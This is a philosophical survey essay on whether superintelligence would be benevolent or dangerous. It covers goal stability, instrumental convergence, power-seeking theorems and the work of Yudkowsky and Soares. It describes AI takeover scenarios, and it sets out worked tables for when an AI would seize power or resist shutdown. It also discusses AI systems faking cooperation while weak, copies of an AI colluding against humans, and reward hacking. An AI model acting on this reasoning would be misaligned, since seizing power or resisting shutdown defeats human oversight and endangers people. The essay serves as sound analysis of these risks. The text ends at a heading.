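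Bentham's Bulldog could reply that the man is missing one fact, that Tuesday's pain is worth avoiding. He compares moral truths to mathematical truths, which a machine would need to know to take over the world. If it could discover mathematical truths by reasoning, he sees no reason it could not discover moral truths too.

But a machine has practical reasons to get its mathematics right, since a mistake in calculus would make its rockets miss. Believing that only paperclips matter would cause no such failure. Reasoning can succeed without this kind of feedback, as mathematicians have discovered many truths with no practical use. However, they do so partly by looking for contradictions, and the belief that only paperclips matter does not seem to contradict anything. A machine's moral beliefs could therefore be wrong without any contradiction to reveal the error.

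#### Goal stability

A machine that could change its final goal for a better one might still have no reason to, because it would judge the change by the goal it already had, like Häggström's paperclip maker. Writers on AI call this goal stability, and they expect an agent to want to keep almost any final goal it has.

Goal stability also gives an agent a reason not to think too hard about its goal. Suppose an AI expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it leaves its goal alone. It estimates a 5% chance that reflecting on the value of paperclips would persuade it to stop making them, so it expects to make only 950 if it reflects. It will therefore choose not to reflect, unless doing so would also improve its planning enough to raise production by more than about 5.3%. Dung concludes that a superintelligence might be able to reconsider its final goals but not want to.

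Humans regularly reconsider their final goals, and Dung offers two explanations for this difference from AIs. One is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This seems doubtful, since hunger strikers sometimes starve to death for a cause, and most parents would say they want their children's happiness for its own sake. His other explanation is that humans and AIs are very different. Training may fix an AI's goals by a process that has little to do with its reasoning, while human goals and reasoning may be harder to separate.

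It is also puzzling how any mind could rationally revise a final goal. Petersen (2020) points out in *Machines learning values* that judging one final value against another seems to require a further standard, so it is hard to explain a change of final goal as a choice that serves a goal.

But many changes of goal are not chosen. A man may take a teaching job for the salary and, after a few years, care about his students for their own sake. He never decided to care, and if he had known that it would keep him from a better-paid career, he might have turned the job down. An AI's goals could similarly change through experiences whose effects it did not foresee or training it did not control. A superintelligence would presumably be better at foreseeing and preventing such changes, so goals should become more stable as intelligence increases. They are least stable in an AI that is still learning,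 and in one with several conflicting goals and no fixed way to rank them.

A more basic objection, open to a follower of Kant, is that the goal-stability argument assumes Hume's view of motivation. It explains why an agent would not change its goal on the assumption that only its existing goals can motivate it. Kant denied that assumption, and Dung presents his own reasoning as conditional on it. The argument therefore cannot be used to show that Hume was right.

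#### Whether the right goals would favour humans

Oxford University Press's post argues that even if Kant was right and superintelligences do converge on the correct values, it is human-centred to assume that those values would be good for us. A superintelligence would want to understand the universe, because understanding helps with almost any goal. It might then discover a God or some cosmic purpose and adopt that purpose as its own, and the purpose might have nothing to do with humans. A reader of *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* worried similarly that if our present moral beliefs are mistaken, the correct ones could look almost arbitrary to us.

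The post also warns that engineers trying to build a friendly superintelligence could build one capable of discovering that we don't matter. To look after us reliably, a machine might have to understand from the inside what it is like to have relationships go badly or goals come to nothing. That would make it a rational agent, and if Kant was right, its values would then converge with those of other rational agents. A cruder machine that was merely very efficient at achieving its goals might never go through this change.

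This possibility is speculative, and one could just as easily imagine a cosmic purpose that gave humans a central place. But it makes the argument from reason less than purely reassuring, because the better a mind is at discovering surprising moral truths, the less we can rely on it to share our current moral views.

### Learning about people and learning right from wrong

Intelligence might also improve a mind's goals through the way it develops. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations have a common root. If so, nobody could simply remove an AI's morality and leave the rest of its intelligence intact. His reasoning, in outline, is this:

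1. An agent with general intelligence has to predict other agents and learn from them.
2. To do this well, it has to represent their needs, aims and beliefs from their own point of view, and to cooperate with them.
3. These abilities are also a large part of what makes an agent responsive to moral considerations.
4. Therefore, agents that develop general intelligence will tend to become responsive to moral considerations too.

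Much of Railton's evidence comes from infants and young children. An infant who refused to trust her senses or the people around her until she had proof would never get the experience she needed to learn whom to trust. By nine months, infants can work out other people's goals from their behaviour. During their second year, they will spontaneously help an adult, even a stranger, finish a task he has failed at. Three- and four-year-olds in several cultures will refuse to follow a rule from someone in authority if they think it unfair or too harmful. He takes this as a sign that children learn a good deal of ethics much as they learn language, without anyone teaching them most of the rules.

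Railton also compares two-year-olds with chimpanzees of the same age, who are said to be about as good at solving problems on their own. But two-year-olds can work with others on a task in which each plays a different part, and will share the reward afterwards without encouragement. Railton thinks this ability, which even adult chimpanzees lack, explains much of the later growth of human intelligence, because it allowed people to build up languages and shared knowledge.

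Railton's polls of his students at the University of Michigan suggest that moral judgment relies on the skills we use to predict people. About 80% of the students say one should divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. But about 75% say one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Some psychologists attribute the difference to our revulsion at killing someone with our own hands.

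Railton therefore devised two cases in which nobody uses force. In one, you beckon to a man across the track, and he steps in front of the trolley and stops it. Between 60% and 70% of students say that beckoning to him is wrong. In the other, you wave the five workers off the track, but a sixth man responds to the gesture by stepping onto the track and dies. Between 70% and 90% of students say that you should wave.

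He then asked how much the students would trust a roommate who had done each of these things. Most would trust her less if she had pushed the man or beckoned to him, but their trust would not change if she had diverted the trolley or waved. Railton infers that the students had been judging what kind of person would act in each way. He calls the polls only suggestive because they were not controlled experiments. The polls support his claim that moral judgment uses general knowledge of people, but they do not show that everyone with that knowledge will use it for moral purposes.

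Dung objects that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A skilled fraudster needs to know what an elderly widow hopes for and whom she trusts, and he sees these things from her point of view so that he can rob her.

Railton partly anticipates this. He accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but thinks they exploit communities they could not have built. Self-driving cars that pooled what they learned on the road would soon drive better than cars whose owners kept the data to gain an advantage over one another. If the most capable minds come from communities, and communities depend on trust, then fraudsters will not be the most capable minds.

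This is a good reply about individual fraudsters, but it is less convincing about AIs, because an AI might form a community with copies of itself. A thousand copies with the same final goal could share everything they learned and trust one another completely, while treating humans as the fraudster treats the widow. Railton notes that as infants become more sophisticated, they start to favour people they see as members of their own group. So even if intelligence requires cooperation, it does not require cooperation with everybody.

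#### Rewards in machine learning

Dung also draws on how engineers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, they choose a reward function, a rule that scores the system, and the system learns to maximize its score. They can use nearly any reward function, as long as the system earns rewards often enough to learn from them. Some systems have become superhumanly good at earning rewards that made no sense. For example, a system playing a video game may learn to score points indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended. In these systems, skill seems to constrain goals very little.

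But the skills in Dung's examples are mostly narrow, and he leaves open whether the same is true of the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have. Suppose engineers could produce a machine able to teach, negotiate and run a laboratory only by rewarding it for helping the people it worked with. Its abilities would then limit which rewards could have been used to train it, and perhaps which goals it could have. Railton's view would be right about such machines, although for a different reason from the one he gives.

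Even a machine rewarded for kindness might not want to help people for their own sake. A waiter who earns tips by being warm to his customers may grow fond of them, or may only get good at seeming fond of them. Dung assumes, on a fairly undemanding account of what goals are, that the reward function determines the machine's final goal. If that assumption is false, neither a kind reward nor a foolish one is guaranteed to produce a machine with a matching goal.

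#### Loosemore and the instruction to make people happy

The difference between understanding and caring was also central to a dispute about a scenario in which an AI told to maximise human pleasure puts everybody on a permanent drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued that this could not happen, because an AI that misunderstood people so badly would never become powerful enough to be dangerous. It would also misunderstand most other subtle things, such as which end of a weapon to point at the enemy.

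Loosemore is right that such a misunderstanding would be odd in a superintelligence, but the machine might understand the instruction perfectly and still follow a different goal. Similarly, a tenant may know that his landlord meant to ban all pets and still keep a snake because the lease mentions only cats and dogs.

Preventing this by programming the machine to do what people mean would be hard, because the programmers would have to specify that goal before the machine was intelligent enough to understand what they meant. They could not ask the finished superintelligence how to write its first version. If they got the goal slightly wrong, the machine would later understand their mistake better than they did, but would have no motive to correct it.

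With large language models, developers may no longer have to define kindness in advance. They first train a model on huge amounts of text and then train it to respond in particular ways, so it may already have a good idea of what kindness is when they start to reward it for being kind. They still have to make the model act on what it understands, and they cannot infer that it cares about kindness just because it can explain what kindness is.

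### Feeling what other minds feel

The philosopher David Pearce, in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, denies that understanding and caring can come apart so easily. He accepts that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests, know that their victims suffer and don't care. But he thinks that they know it only in a thin sense, as a person blind from birth might know that tomatoes are red. His argument has roughly these steps:

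1. How an experience feels is an objective fact about the world.
2. A mind that fully understood the world would know how every other mind's experiences feel.
3. To know this fully, it would have to feel those experiences as if they were its own.
4. A mind that felt others' pain as its own would not wantonly hurt them.
5. Therefore, a mind that fully understood the world would be benevolent.

Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else being touched feel a touch on their own body. He imagines a superintelligence whose far more powerful version of this ability would let it know your thoughts and feelings better than you do. He calls it a "full-spectrum" superintelligence because it would grasp the subjective side of minds as well as their structure. To it, even normal humans would seem a little like sociopaths, since each of us acts as if the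 world centred on our own life. Pearce considers this self-centredness an intellectual error as well as a moral failing, and thinks evolution has favoured it because it helps us reproduce.

A reader, G. Gordon Worley III, objected that this assumes a superintelligence would understand others as humans do, using the same machinery with which it models itself. When we watch someone trap a finger in a door, we may wince because our brains partly simulate the injury. A machine could instead predict the victim's behaviour from a separate model, without simulating the injury itself. Railton also thinks an artificial system could simulate other people's states without reliving their experiences. He adds that it could still give weight to their goals, but this would not follow from the accuracy of its simulation.

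The blog's author replied to Worley by distinguishing full-spectrum intelligence from the power to change the world. A machine without feelings might be able to take over the world, but its understanding would remain incomplete because it could not explore what different experiences are like. This reply protects Pearce's conclusion but greatly narrows its scope. A mind now counts as fully intelligent only if it feels what others feel, so the argument no longer applies to every mind that could outwit us. Pearce grants that an extremely powerful computer without feelings could fill the universe with either bliss or suffering, and would not understand the significance of what it was doing.

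Even a mind that felt everyone's pain might not be safe. A nurse who found her patients' pain unbearable could look for a different job instead of a better treatment, and a superintelligence might similarly switch off its ability to feel others' pain. It might also want to end the pain as quickly as possible. If it felt all 60 units of suffering in the hypothetical world as its own, it would have a selfish reason, as well as any moral one, to kill everyone painlessly, as Smart's ruler could with his weapon. But it would also feel the 100 units of happiness, so its choice would depend on how it weighed the two.

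Pearce says only that such a mind could not "wantonly" hurt anyone. He doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want humans to keep existing in their present form, and suggests it might turn the matter in your body into a "blissful smart angel". This resembles replacing everybody with happier people, which many of us would regard as killing.

A person can know that other people's pain is real without giving it the same weight as her own. She may know, for example, that a stranger's toothache hurts as much as hers would, and still spend more on her own dentist. Pearce regards this as a kind of delusion, but it need not involve any false belief.

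### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways intelligence might lead a machine to treat people well: doing so might serve its other goals, it might acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely to happen in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately arrange it.

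#### Cooperation for advantage

The most familiar argument is that cooperation is advantageous, which gives even people with no other reason to be good a reason to behave well. A shopkeeper who cares only about money will still give correct change if cheating would lose him customers. Greater intelligence may make him more honest, since he can better foresee the consequences of getting caught. Railton refers to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in the seventeenth century that strangers can benefit from cooperating if each is willing to start and to reciprocate. Game theorists have since found that such a strategy can spread through a population and survive against more opportunistic ones. Railton hopes that superintelligent machines would see that humans are "more valuable as cooperation partners than as peons or fodder".

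Lincoln Cannon's *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) describes a talk in which Fox explained the weakness of relying on a superintelligence to be benevolent for its own advantage. Such benevolence depends on others' ability to monitor, punish and reward, and humans may be unable to do any of these to a superintelligence.

An invented example shows how the restraint weakens. Suppose a machine with no concern for people can either keep cooperating with them or try to seize everything they have. If it tries, it gains 150 if it succeeds and loses 200 if people defeat and punish it. With a 50% chance of success, the expected value of trying is 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200, or −25. The table shows what the machine will do at different levels of strength, depending on how much it gains from cooperation.

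| Chance of success | Expected value of trying | If cooperation is worth 100 | If cooperation is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −25 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 70% | 45 | Cooperate | Seize |
| 90% | 115 | Seize | Seize |

When cooperation is worth 100, the machine will turn on people only if its chance of success is above about 86%. When cooperation is worth only 20, that threshold falls to about 63%. As the machine grows stronger, its chance of success tends to rise and the value of cooperation tends to fall, because a machine that can do most things for itself gains less from human help. The same intelligence that made it a reliable partner when it was weak therefore lets it recognize when it would gain more by turning on people.

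Economists might object that even a much more capable party can gain from trade. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still benefits from employing him, because she earns more in court than she would save by doing her own typing. *What would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* describes a similar possibility for humans and AI, called mutualism, in which each provides something the other values, as different species sometimes do. But the secretary needs land for food and housing. If that land could instead power a machine that types more than he does, an employer who cared only about typing would want the land. The lawyer's gain from trade protects the secretary only as long as she cannot take the land, or has some other reason not to.

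Fox used our treatment of horses as an example of these limits. People fed and housed many horses while they needed them for farming and transport, but kept far fewer once they had engines. Cannon answered that the growing influence of the animal rights movement suggests a more hopeful pattern. That may be so, but the movement's supporters rarely expect horses to repay them. If humans have become kinder to animals they no longer need, the cause must be something other than self-interest.

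Other powerful AIs might protect humans even if humans could not protect themselves. A machine that wanted its equals to trust it might avoid breaking its promises to anyone, including humans. This would require the other AIs to notice how it treated humans and to regard that as evidence of how it would treat them. They might not, since many people who eat meat are honest with their neighbours, who do not trust them any less for eating it. Cooperation for advantage also does not protect people from a malevolent mind, which gains nothing from a peaceful exchange that leaves them unharmed.

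#### Lasting dispositions and valuing human welfare

A disposition can outlast the circumstances that made it useful. A girl whose parents punish her for lying may grow into a woman who tells the truth even when nobody could catch her in a lie. Similarly, an AI that learned to cooperate while it was weak might keep cooperating after it became strong. Railton has something like this in mind when he hopes machines will "grow up socially" as our partners.

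Whether an AI would keep cooperating once people could no longer punish it depends on what it had learned. It might have acquired a lasting concern for its partners, or only the rule that it should cooperate with anyone able to punish it. Both would produce the same behaviour while people could punish it, so good behaviour then would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. Goal stability could help, because an AI with a real concern for people would want to keep that concern, but stability would equally help to preserve a selfish goal.

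Cannon doubts that a civilisation could survive long enough to create or become superintelligent beings without growing more benevolent, because people with increasingly powerful weapons would otherwise destroy themselves first. He also doubts that a superintelligence could last if it was too inflexible to respond to the pressures that, in his view, have made humans more benevolent. These pressures may favour restraint between rivals who can destroy each other, but it is less clear that they favour kindness towards those who pose no threat. A single machine that took power quickly might never face such pressures.

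Finally, a machine might value human welfare for its own sake, in which case its concern for us would not depend on how strong we were. Fox thought this unlikely to happen by chance. As Cannon reports, he pointed out that humans could survive in very few of the vast number of ways the universe's atoms could be arranged. A mind with a complex goal chosen at random would therefore probably prefer an arrangement without us. But engineers do not choose goals at random, and an AI trained on human writing or through work with people is more likely than a mind with a random goal to want a world that includes humans.

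Cannon also wondered whether a machine with a simple goal would defeat itself by destroying the world in which that goal made sense. For example, a chess machine that killed all the other players would have no tournaments left to win. This would restrain a machine whose goal was to beat human opponents, but one whose goal was only to win games could keep a weak chess program to play against. Despite these disagreements, Cannon fully accepts Fox's conclusion that designers should work to build benevolence into a superintelligence instead of relying on it to emerge.

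## Arguments that greater intelligence makes an agent more dangerous

If benevolence does not emerge by itself, a superintelligence could threaten us in two ways. It might hate people, resent them or want to rule them, as machines often do in films. Or it might have nothing against us but kill us while pursuing another goal, as a builder might pave over an anthill. Many writers on AI dismiss the first threat, but their reasons mostly don't apply to the second.

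### Malice as an evolved trait

A person who is punched in the nose will probably punch back, but Yudkowsky suggests in *Creating Friendly AI* that an AI might not. A young AI that had never met hostility might conclude only that it should not stand in the same place next time. If it knew more about people, it might realize that the attacker meant to do damage and politely ask him to stop wanting to. Hitting him back would be a strange idea, because it would hurt a human, which the AI has no reason to want, and would not repair the damage.

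Retaliation seems natural to us because people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Our ancestors benefited from this whether or not they understood it, so evolution gave them a reflex to retaliate, with adrenaline and clenched fists. Yudkowsky calls such a reflex a complex functional adaptation, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that one would appear by itself in a computer program.

An AI could still decide to retaliate if this served some other goal, but it would stop whenever retaliation was no longer useful. It would also gain little by making retaliation a reflex. Human synapses work at about 200 steps a second, which leaves a person in a fight no time to reason. A processor that runs at two billion steps a second has time to work out whether retaliating is a good idea each time.

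Yudkowsky similarly argues that a designer would have to add selfishness to a mind, not suppress selfishness that is already there. Humans have self-centred goals because natural selection acts mainly on individuals. An AI that runs a city's traffic might want 512 gigabytes of memory because it needs them to predict congestion. If someone who hated the machine removed one gigabyte, the AI would register a problem for the traffic but need not feel personally attacked. Yudkowsky also warns against adding selfishness, because other instincts limit it in humans, while an AI that valued only itself would be selfish without such limits, as a bacterium is.

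He gives a similar explanation of rebellion. Our ancestors lived in tribes where rank affected who got food and mates, so they evolved to resent low status and plot against chiefs. They also evolved to overrate themselves, because a candidate for chief who sincerely but mistakenly believes he would do the best job is more convincing than a liar. An AI without this history has no more reason to overrate itself than to overrate anything else.

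The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that wanting to dominate others is not part of intelligence, as did the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun in a 2019 article. They say humans often want to dominate because they descend from social animals that competed for rank, and that an AI has no such ancestors. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites all three among researchers who suggest that people may fear power-seeking machines only because they imagine machines as human.

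This is a good argument against expecting malice from intelligence alone, but it applies equally to kindness, because compassion and loyalty are also evolved adaptations. Yudkowsky thinks that almost any AI would find it useful to stay on good terms with people while they were roughly its equals, even if its final goal was to build a 200-foot cheesecake or to exterminate humanity. But human friends often stand by each other even when they no longer benefit from it. He suspects that evolution favoured this because our ancestors could not foresee which friends they would need, and because people prefer allies who will not desert them. An AI would not acquire this kind of loyalty merely by working out what was useful. So the evolutionary argument leads us to expect a mind that is indifferent to us, which is not very reassuring.

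It also assumes a mind that starts from scratch. In a footnote, Yudkowsky grants that a fairly stupid AI could pick up the idea of punching back from human literature, although it might instead burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. Companies now train language models on huge amounts of human writing, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* holds that these models get most of their values from the people who wrote it. That writing includes threats and revenge tragedies as well as love letters and condolences, so a mind that learned from it could acquire malice or kindness without having evolved either.

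### Harm without malice

An AI could be dangerous without any of these human motives. Yudkowsky imagines a traffic controller whose only final goal is to keep traffic moving, and which starts running over pedestrians to increase speeds. It does this because it has never had the thought that running people over is bad, not because it has decided that traffic matters more than people. A more intelligent controller with the same goal would find more ways to clear the road.

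Instrumental convergence makes this danger more general, because some means would serve almost any goal. Omohundro proposed several in 2008, and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. An agent can usually achieve more if it stays in existence, keeps its present final goal, improves its own abilities and acquires information and resources. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee if it has been destroyed, whether the person who wants the coffee is good or bad. Tarsney notes that most of these means are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens.

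Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power could help most agents achieve their goals, it doesn't follow that most agents would pursue it, or that they would go so far as to permanently disempower humanity if they did. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that an AI would have no such scruples, or that they would be too weak to stop it.

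Some items on the list are also open to dispute. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions that an agent may gain by changing its goals if other agents can see them. If it made itself always want to honour contracts, for example, others would be more willing to deal with it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. Suppose a medical student stops wanting to be a doctor and drops out. He has not failed to do what his goal requires, because he no longer has that goal.

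This seems right about the student after he has changed his mind. But an agent that can foresee a change in its goal still has the usual reason to prevent it. The timing problem therefore makes goal preservation less of a rational requirement, but it gives us little reason to expect machines to neglect it.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty. The argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If an action promotes a goal whenever it makes success more likely, then buying a lottery ticket promotes the goal of becoming rich, yet many people who want to be rich sensibly don't buy one. The paper considers two kinds of account, one of them based on probability, and argues that neither supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

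### The three-in-four result

Turner and colleagues investigated mathematically whether machines really tend to seek power or whether people only read that tendency into them. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. To represent high intelligence, they assume the agent follows an optimal policy, meaning it always does whatever earns the most reward in the long run. The agent's power in a state is roughly how much reward it could earn from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. They prove that, when the environment has certain symmetries, states with more options give more power, and keeping options open is optimal for most sets of rewards.

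A toy case shows why. Suppose an agent can stop at outcome A, or move on and then choose between B, C and D. We draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent should stop only if A has the highest reward, so moving on is optimal three times in four.

Counting gives the same answer. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can go to the four outcomes in 24 orders, and A gets the 4 in six of them. If A means being switched off, an agent with random rewards will usually prefer to stay on, although nobody gave it a survival instinct. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, the agent would prefer to stay on 99 times in 100.

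For a similar environment, Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the ways of shuffling any given set of rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised that share to at least three-quarters. It also suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, where the player has a huge number of options while alive, dying immediately would be best under perhaps only one set of rewards in a million.

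#### What the result does not show

Nobody designs an AI by shuffling its rewards, so we cannot infer that three in four AIs would resist being switched off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they add that this may be hard. Thorstad illustrates the problem with his own values. If he meets an old lady at a crossing, he can help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three-quarters of the ways of shuffling these numbers would make him a criminal. This does not mean he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because his values were shaped by his upbringing and his ability to learn, not assigned at random.

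The result also depends on how we count outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had ten states and the agent could otherwise choose only between B, C and D, an agent with random rewards would prefer Dreamland 10 times in 13. One could then make AIs safe simply by telling them about Dreamland, which is absurd. A sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, because counting sheep in one is much like counting sheep in another. In that case, we can't predict what the agent will do from the number of states on each side.

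Defenders of the theorem could answer that the outcomes open to a free agent do differ, and that few goals would make an agent indifferent between a bridge, a symphony and a cure for malaria. This reply seems fair, but it means we have to know something about what agents care about before we count the outcomes.

"Power" in the theorem means only the ability to achieve a range of goals, so an agent that wants to save whales will want power too. The toy case involves no other people, so it can't show that the agent would harm anyone.

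#### Results for agents with unknown goals

Tarsney drops most of Turner and colleagues' assumptions about rewards and environments. He imagines an agent with randomly generated goals, where no outcome is more likely than any other to be its favourite, any set of preferences is possible, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He then compares the probabilities of different outcomes that the agent could bring about after each choice. If one choice lets the agent do everything that another would and something more, the agent is more likely to make that choice. If the choice extends its abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to make it. This supports the idea that most agents would want to survive, because a surviving agent can still do nothing, and so has at least the options it would have if it were dead.

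Real choices are rarely so one-sided. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have the power either to rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or to raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with anything except outcome D should rule out D, since favouring another outcome would leave a 1/6 chance of D. An agent that wants only outcome A should raise the chance of A to 1/2, since ruling out another outcome would give A only a 1/3 chance. Which option offers more power therefore depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Tarsney proves that no way of ranking every possible pair of choices by power can avoid this problem.

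In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also gives agents random desires, and finds that they tend to leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more choices open for later. To see why they leave less to chance, suppose an agent can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin flip between C and D, and values each of the four at a random number between 0 and 1. All three options are worth 0.5 on average, but the flip is the best option only about 29% of the time instead of a third, because the average of two random numbers is less likely to be very high than a single one.

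According to Tarsney, Gallow does not think that power-seeking is among the goals that agents converge on. Gallow objects that defining power as the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up makes the claim true but trivial. The biases he finds could make an agent either more or less dangerous. An agent that dislikes chance might find unpredictable humans a nuisance, but it might also dislike the idea of a war with them for the same reason.

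### From seeking power to destroying the world

Even an agent that certainly wanted power would need several other features before we could conclude that it would destroy the world:

1. It has an open-ended goal, which more resources would always serve better.
2. Its pursuit of that goal conflicts with what humans need.
3. It can overpower humans.
4. It has no cheaper way of getting what it wants.
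5. Therefore, it destroys the human world.

#### Open-ended goals

A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible will always have a use for another planet, unlike one that wants exactly a hundred. The second machine might keep acquiring resources to make sure it had counted correctly, but the benefit shrinks quickly. If it is already 99.9% sure that it has a hundred, and seizing a factory would make it 99.99% sure, it gains less than a tenth of one percent of the value of reaching its goal. A small risk of losing the paperclips in the attempt would be enough to deter it, because it would go ahead only if the risk and the resources used together mattered less to it than that gain.

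*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that a superintelligence is unlikely to have one overriding goal. Evolution spread our values across many separate mechanisms, and the paper argues that having many values helps an intelligent system stay balanced and cope with an unpredictable world. People with several goals do tend to be less single-minded. A woman who wants a career, a family and a garden is unlikely to give up two of them for a slightly better version of the third. But having several goals can also increase the demand for resources, as governments with dozens of departments seem to keep finding uses for more money.

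#### Conflict with humans

More power for one agent does not always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each will accept whatever another suggests. Each of them has complete power over the toppings. Their power conflicts only when they want different things and will not give way. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

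The further an AI's goals depart from ours, the greater the chance that they are incompatible with human survival. Some departure is likely. Thorstad gives the example of a system rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, which learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. He also cites Stuart Russell's story of a superintelligence asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials.

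Thorstad argues, however, that wrong goals would lead to disaster only if the AI gave far too little weight to human interests, or cared so much about something else that it outweighed them. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would have the wrong goals, but it would probably not kill anyone. Thorstad doubts that capable systems will often have such extreme goals, because they can learn what people mean. When he told GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours and explained why.

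This is decent evidence that the model understood the problem with the plan, but not that it cared about it. Its answer in a conversation may also be a poor guide to what it would do if it had access to a laboratory. Thorstad's argument is stronger against the old examples, in which very simple programs pursued badly chosen rewards, than against the possibility that an intelligent system understands what we want but pursues a different goal.

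#### Overwhelming ability

Moving on costs nothing in the toy case, but an AI that tried to stop people from switching it off might fail. Tarsney thinks it would be especially interesting to know how often an agent with random goals would seek power when its chance of success was limited and failure was costly. We can get a rough idea by adapting the toy case. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an agent that tries to move on and fails gets 0. The probability that it should try is then

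q × n / (n + 1),

where q is its chance of success and n is the number of outcomes it could choose between afterwards.

| Chance of success | Should try, with 3 outcomes to choose from | Should try, with 99 outcomes to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 20% |
| 50% | 38% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 79% |
| 100% | 75% | 99% |

Most of these agents should give in when they are weak and resist when they are strong. Their goals are equally random in every row, so only their ability makes the difference. This is probably the clearest sense in which greater intelligence makes an agent more dangerous, and it fits the earlier point about cooperation as a restraint. But some agents should try to resist even in the top row, because they happen to place a very low value on being switched off.

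Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility could do better than to have it, whatever the agent wanted, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. But in a world with many strong competitors, like ours, pursuing power is risky and can mean giving up other things the agent wants, such as a quiet life, so his results would be little help in predicting what AIs will do. Their relevance therefore depends largely on whether one AI could become far more powerful than everyone else, which is a question about technology and economics that cannot be answered with the theorems.

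#### Cheaper ways to get what it wants

An AI might also find it easier to avoid us than to fight us. A reader of Caplan's blog cites the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects superintelligent AIs to be interested mainly in one another, as humans are, and points out that we have not exterminated the ants. The reader adds that space suits a superintelligence's projects much better than Earth does. Another reader replies that ants are useful to us and no threat, but humans might be the only threat on Earth to a superintelligent machine.

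Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states. A state can seek power without wiping out all its rivals, partly because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. Likewise, AIs might want power, but not strongly enough to seek our extinction.

A very powerful AI might spare humanity even if it cared about us only slightly, because our survival would require so little of what it had. Suppose it controls 10,000 units of resources and humans need one of them. If it values our survival more than that one unit, it will leave us alone. Yudkowsky considers an AI that would "pension us off" with 1% of the galaxy in return for creating it, which he calls a decent payoff, although less than humanity could have had. An AI with no concern for us would take even the last unit we need if doing so were safe and at all useful.

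### Yudkowsky and Soares on present methods

The strongest current statement of the danger is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* lists the book among works that assume instrumental convergence. Their argument depends on this assumption, because without it an AI with strange goals might not be dangerous.

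Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange goals mainly because engineers now grow AIs more than they design them. Training adjusts an enormous number of internal settings until the system behaves as its makers want, but many different goals could produce that behaviour. By analogy, evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, yet humans enjoy sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's real goals would probably be just as far from what its makers intended, and that very few such goals would be best served by a world with people in it.

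This extreme claim concerns only minds that people are likely to build soon and with particular methods. It would not apply to an upload, to an AI from a civilisation that understood minds much better than we do, or to a being that evolved on another planet. Yudkowsky has spent much of his career working on how to build a safe superintelligence, which would be pointless if intelligence were lethal by itself. In their view, intelligence makes the machine able to kill us, while the methods used to train it make it want things that would lead it to do so.

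The claim that nearly every superintelligence built by present methods would be lethal goes well beyond the formal results, which concern agents with random goals and show at most that many of them would value power. To support the claim, one must also show that training leaves an AI's goals almost as uncontrolled as a random draw, at least as far as human survival is concerned. Thorstad thinks the range of errors narrows as systems become more capable and train on more varied situations. Yudkowsky and Soares think good behaviour in training is little evidence of what a system would do once it could do anything it liked. This disagreement is about what training does to real systems, so decision theory cannot settle it.

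### Goertzel, Caplan and "not automatically nice"

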